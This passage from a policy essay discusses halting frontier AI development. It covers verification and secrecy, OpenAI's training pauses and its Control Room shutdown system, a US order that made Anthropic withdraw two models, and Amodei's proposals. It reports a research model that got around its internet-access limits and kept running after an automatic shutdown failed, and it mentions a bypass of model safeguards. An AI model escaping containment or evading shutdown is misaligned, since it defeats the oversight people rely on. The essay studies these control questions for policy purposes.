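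Verification could also expose secrets. Inspectors who rerun a training job might learn methods that cost a company billions to develop, and a register could show how much computing power a country's armed forces have. Some technical methods are meant to reveal only one fact, such as whether a run exceeded the limit.

Better monitoring normally helps an agreement by making cheating harder, but the details that prove compliance can also show a rival how far ahead it is, or where to attack. Barnett and Scher describe a possible world in which the United States and China hold back each other's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. The threats work only if each side can see what the other is building and can reach it. Either side could then use an accurate list of the other's data centres to choose targets. A government might therefore reject precise monitoring because it reveals too much,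 while its rival rejects loose monitoring because it proves too little. If no level of monitoring satisfies both, they will not reach an agreement, even if each would prefer a mutual halt to a race.

Supporters can answer that monitoring need not reveal everything. A chip can prove that it is within 1,500 kilometres of a server without giving its exact location, and the Chemical Weapons Convention already lets a host cover sensitive equipment during a visit. Scher and Thiergart add that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Relying on access makes an agreement possible sooner but does not answer the objection, because the methods ready now are mostly the intrusive ones. Research on discreet methods could therefore matter as much as diplomacy, since it could make an agreement acceptable to governments that would never open their data centres.

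### OpenAI stops its own models

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has had more practice at halting AI development than any government. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the company's training that summer. The company slowed down because of a security incident involving its models and the AI platform Hugging Face, and because of early evidence that its coming model Astra might have critically dangerous hacking abilities. It also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold. Under a new rule for the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

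On 20 September, a research model got around the limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

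The company has since introduced Control Room, a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how it works. A monitor sends Control Room the number of a suspicious job. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if it does not. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores permissions. If Control Room fails or somebody tampers with it, the software rejects every request until the system is working again.

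Control Room covers all of OpenAI's research jobs on its most advanced models. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, lists it among several safeguards, including a ban on live internet access during such training. Control Room is the best working example of a fast halt, but the 35 seconds begin only after a person or a monitor has decided to act. In September, most of the delay came from reaching that decision and from the failure of the automatic shutdown.

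OpenAI also has advantages that an international authority would lack. It owns or rents the chips, runs the monitors and employs the people who give the order, and it should not have to search for data centres hidden by its own staff. It can end a pause whenever it likes. If the United States assured China that OpenAI had stopped a training run, Chinese officials could not use Control Room to check.

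### Washington makes Anthropic withdraw two models

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. By the company's account, the department told it to suspend access to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

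The government was fast partly because it skipped the usual steps. It did not publish a legal basis, but it probably relied on export rules that let officials impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. Such letters are not new, but Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. It is unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog suggests that the rules fit the case poorly. A rule that directly covered model weights might have fitted better, but the Trump administration had rescinded it in May 2025.

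The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method exposed only a few minor weaknesses that the government already knew about and other public models could also find. No independent body decided who was right before the models went offline. The models returned on 1 July.

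Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that let developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to review a model before release. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) nevertheless says the resulting system is licensing in practice, and adds that the government had not published the framework or said which models it covers.

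The June order shows that a government with legal power over a company can take a model offline the same evening, but not that it could stop development. The order restricted access, and Anthropic kept the models on its own servers. The order could not have recalled published weights either, a limit that *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) also describes.

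Export law is also a strange basis for an international halt. Its purpose is to keep American technology from foreigners, so a rival government would see its use for a halt as an attempt to protect an American advantage rather than as restraint. And Washington could not have expected a developer in China to comply with the same letter.

### Amodei's proposed power to block training

A few days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for a government power to block the release of models that outside tests found unacceptably dangerous, with safeguards against political favouritism. In November, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he outlined legislation that would also let the government block risky training. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model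 to help build the next one.

A power over training would close a gap left by the June order, because a model can be dangerous before its release, as OpenAI's September incident showed. Embedded evaluators could give officials the independent evidence they lacked in June. The waiting period would start automatically, so officials would not have to win an argument about danger while the next model was already in training.

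The weakness is that the power does not exist yet. Amodei (2026) warns in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to act, during which AI can change beyond recognition. This is a good reason to pass the law early, but it also means the law could come too late. Terry (2026) reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. Responding to the first essay in September, Karpf (2026) questioned in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the AI industry should police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A government power would partly meet this objection, though companies could still influence the tests and definitions that officials use.

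Anthropic has started to follow some of the proposals voluntarily. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company has delayed some of its own training. Voluntary steps let evaluators and companies learn before a law exists, but a company under commercial pressure can abandon them.

Even if Congress passed the law, it would cover only developers the United States can regulate. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping American controls on chip exports. Those controls could make verification easier, since fewer countries would have enough chips to need close monitoring. But they also give China a reason to hide the chips it obtains and to distrust an American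 request to count them.
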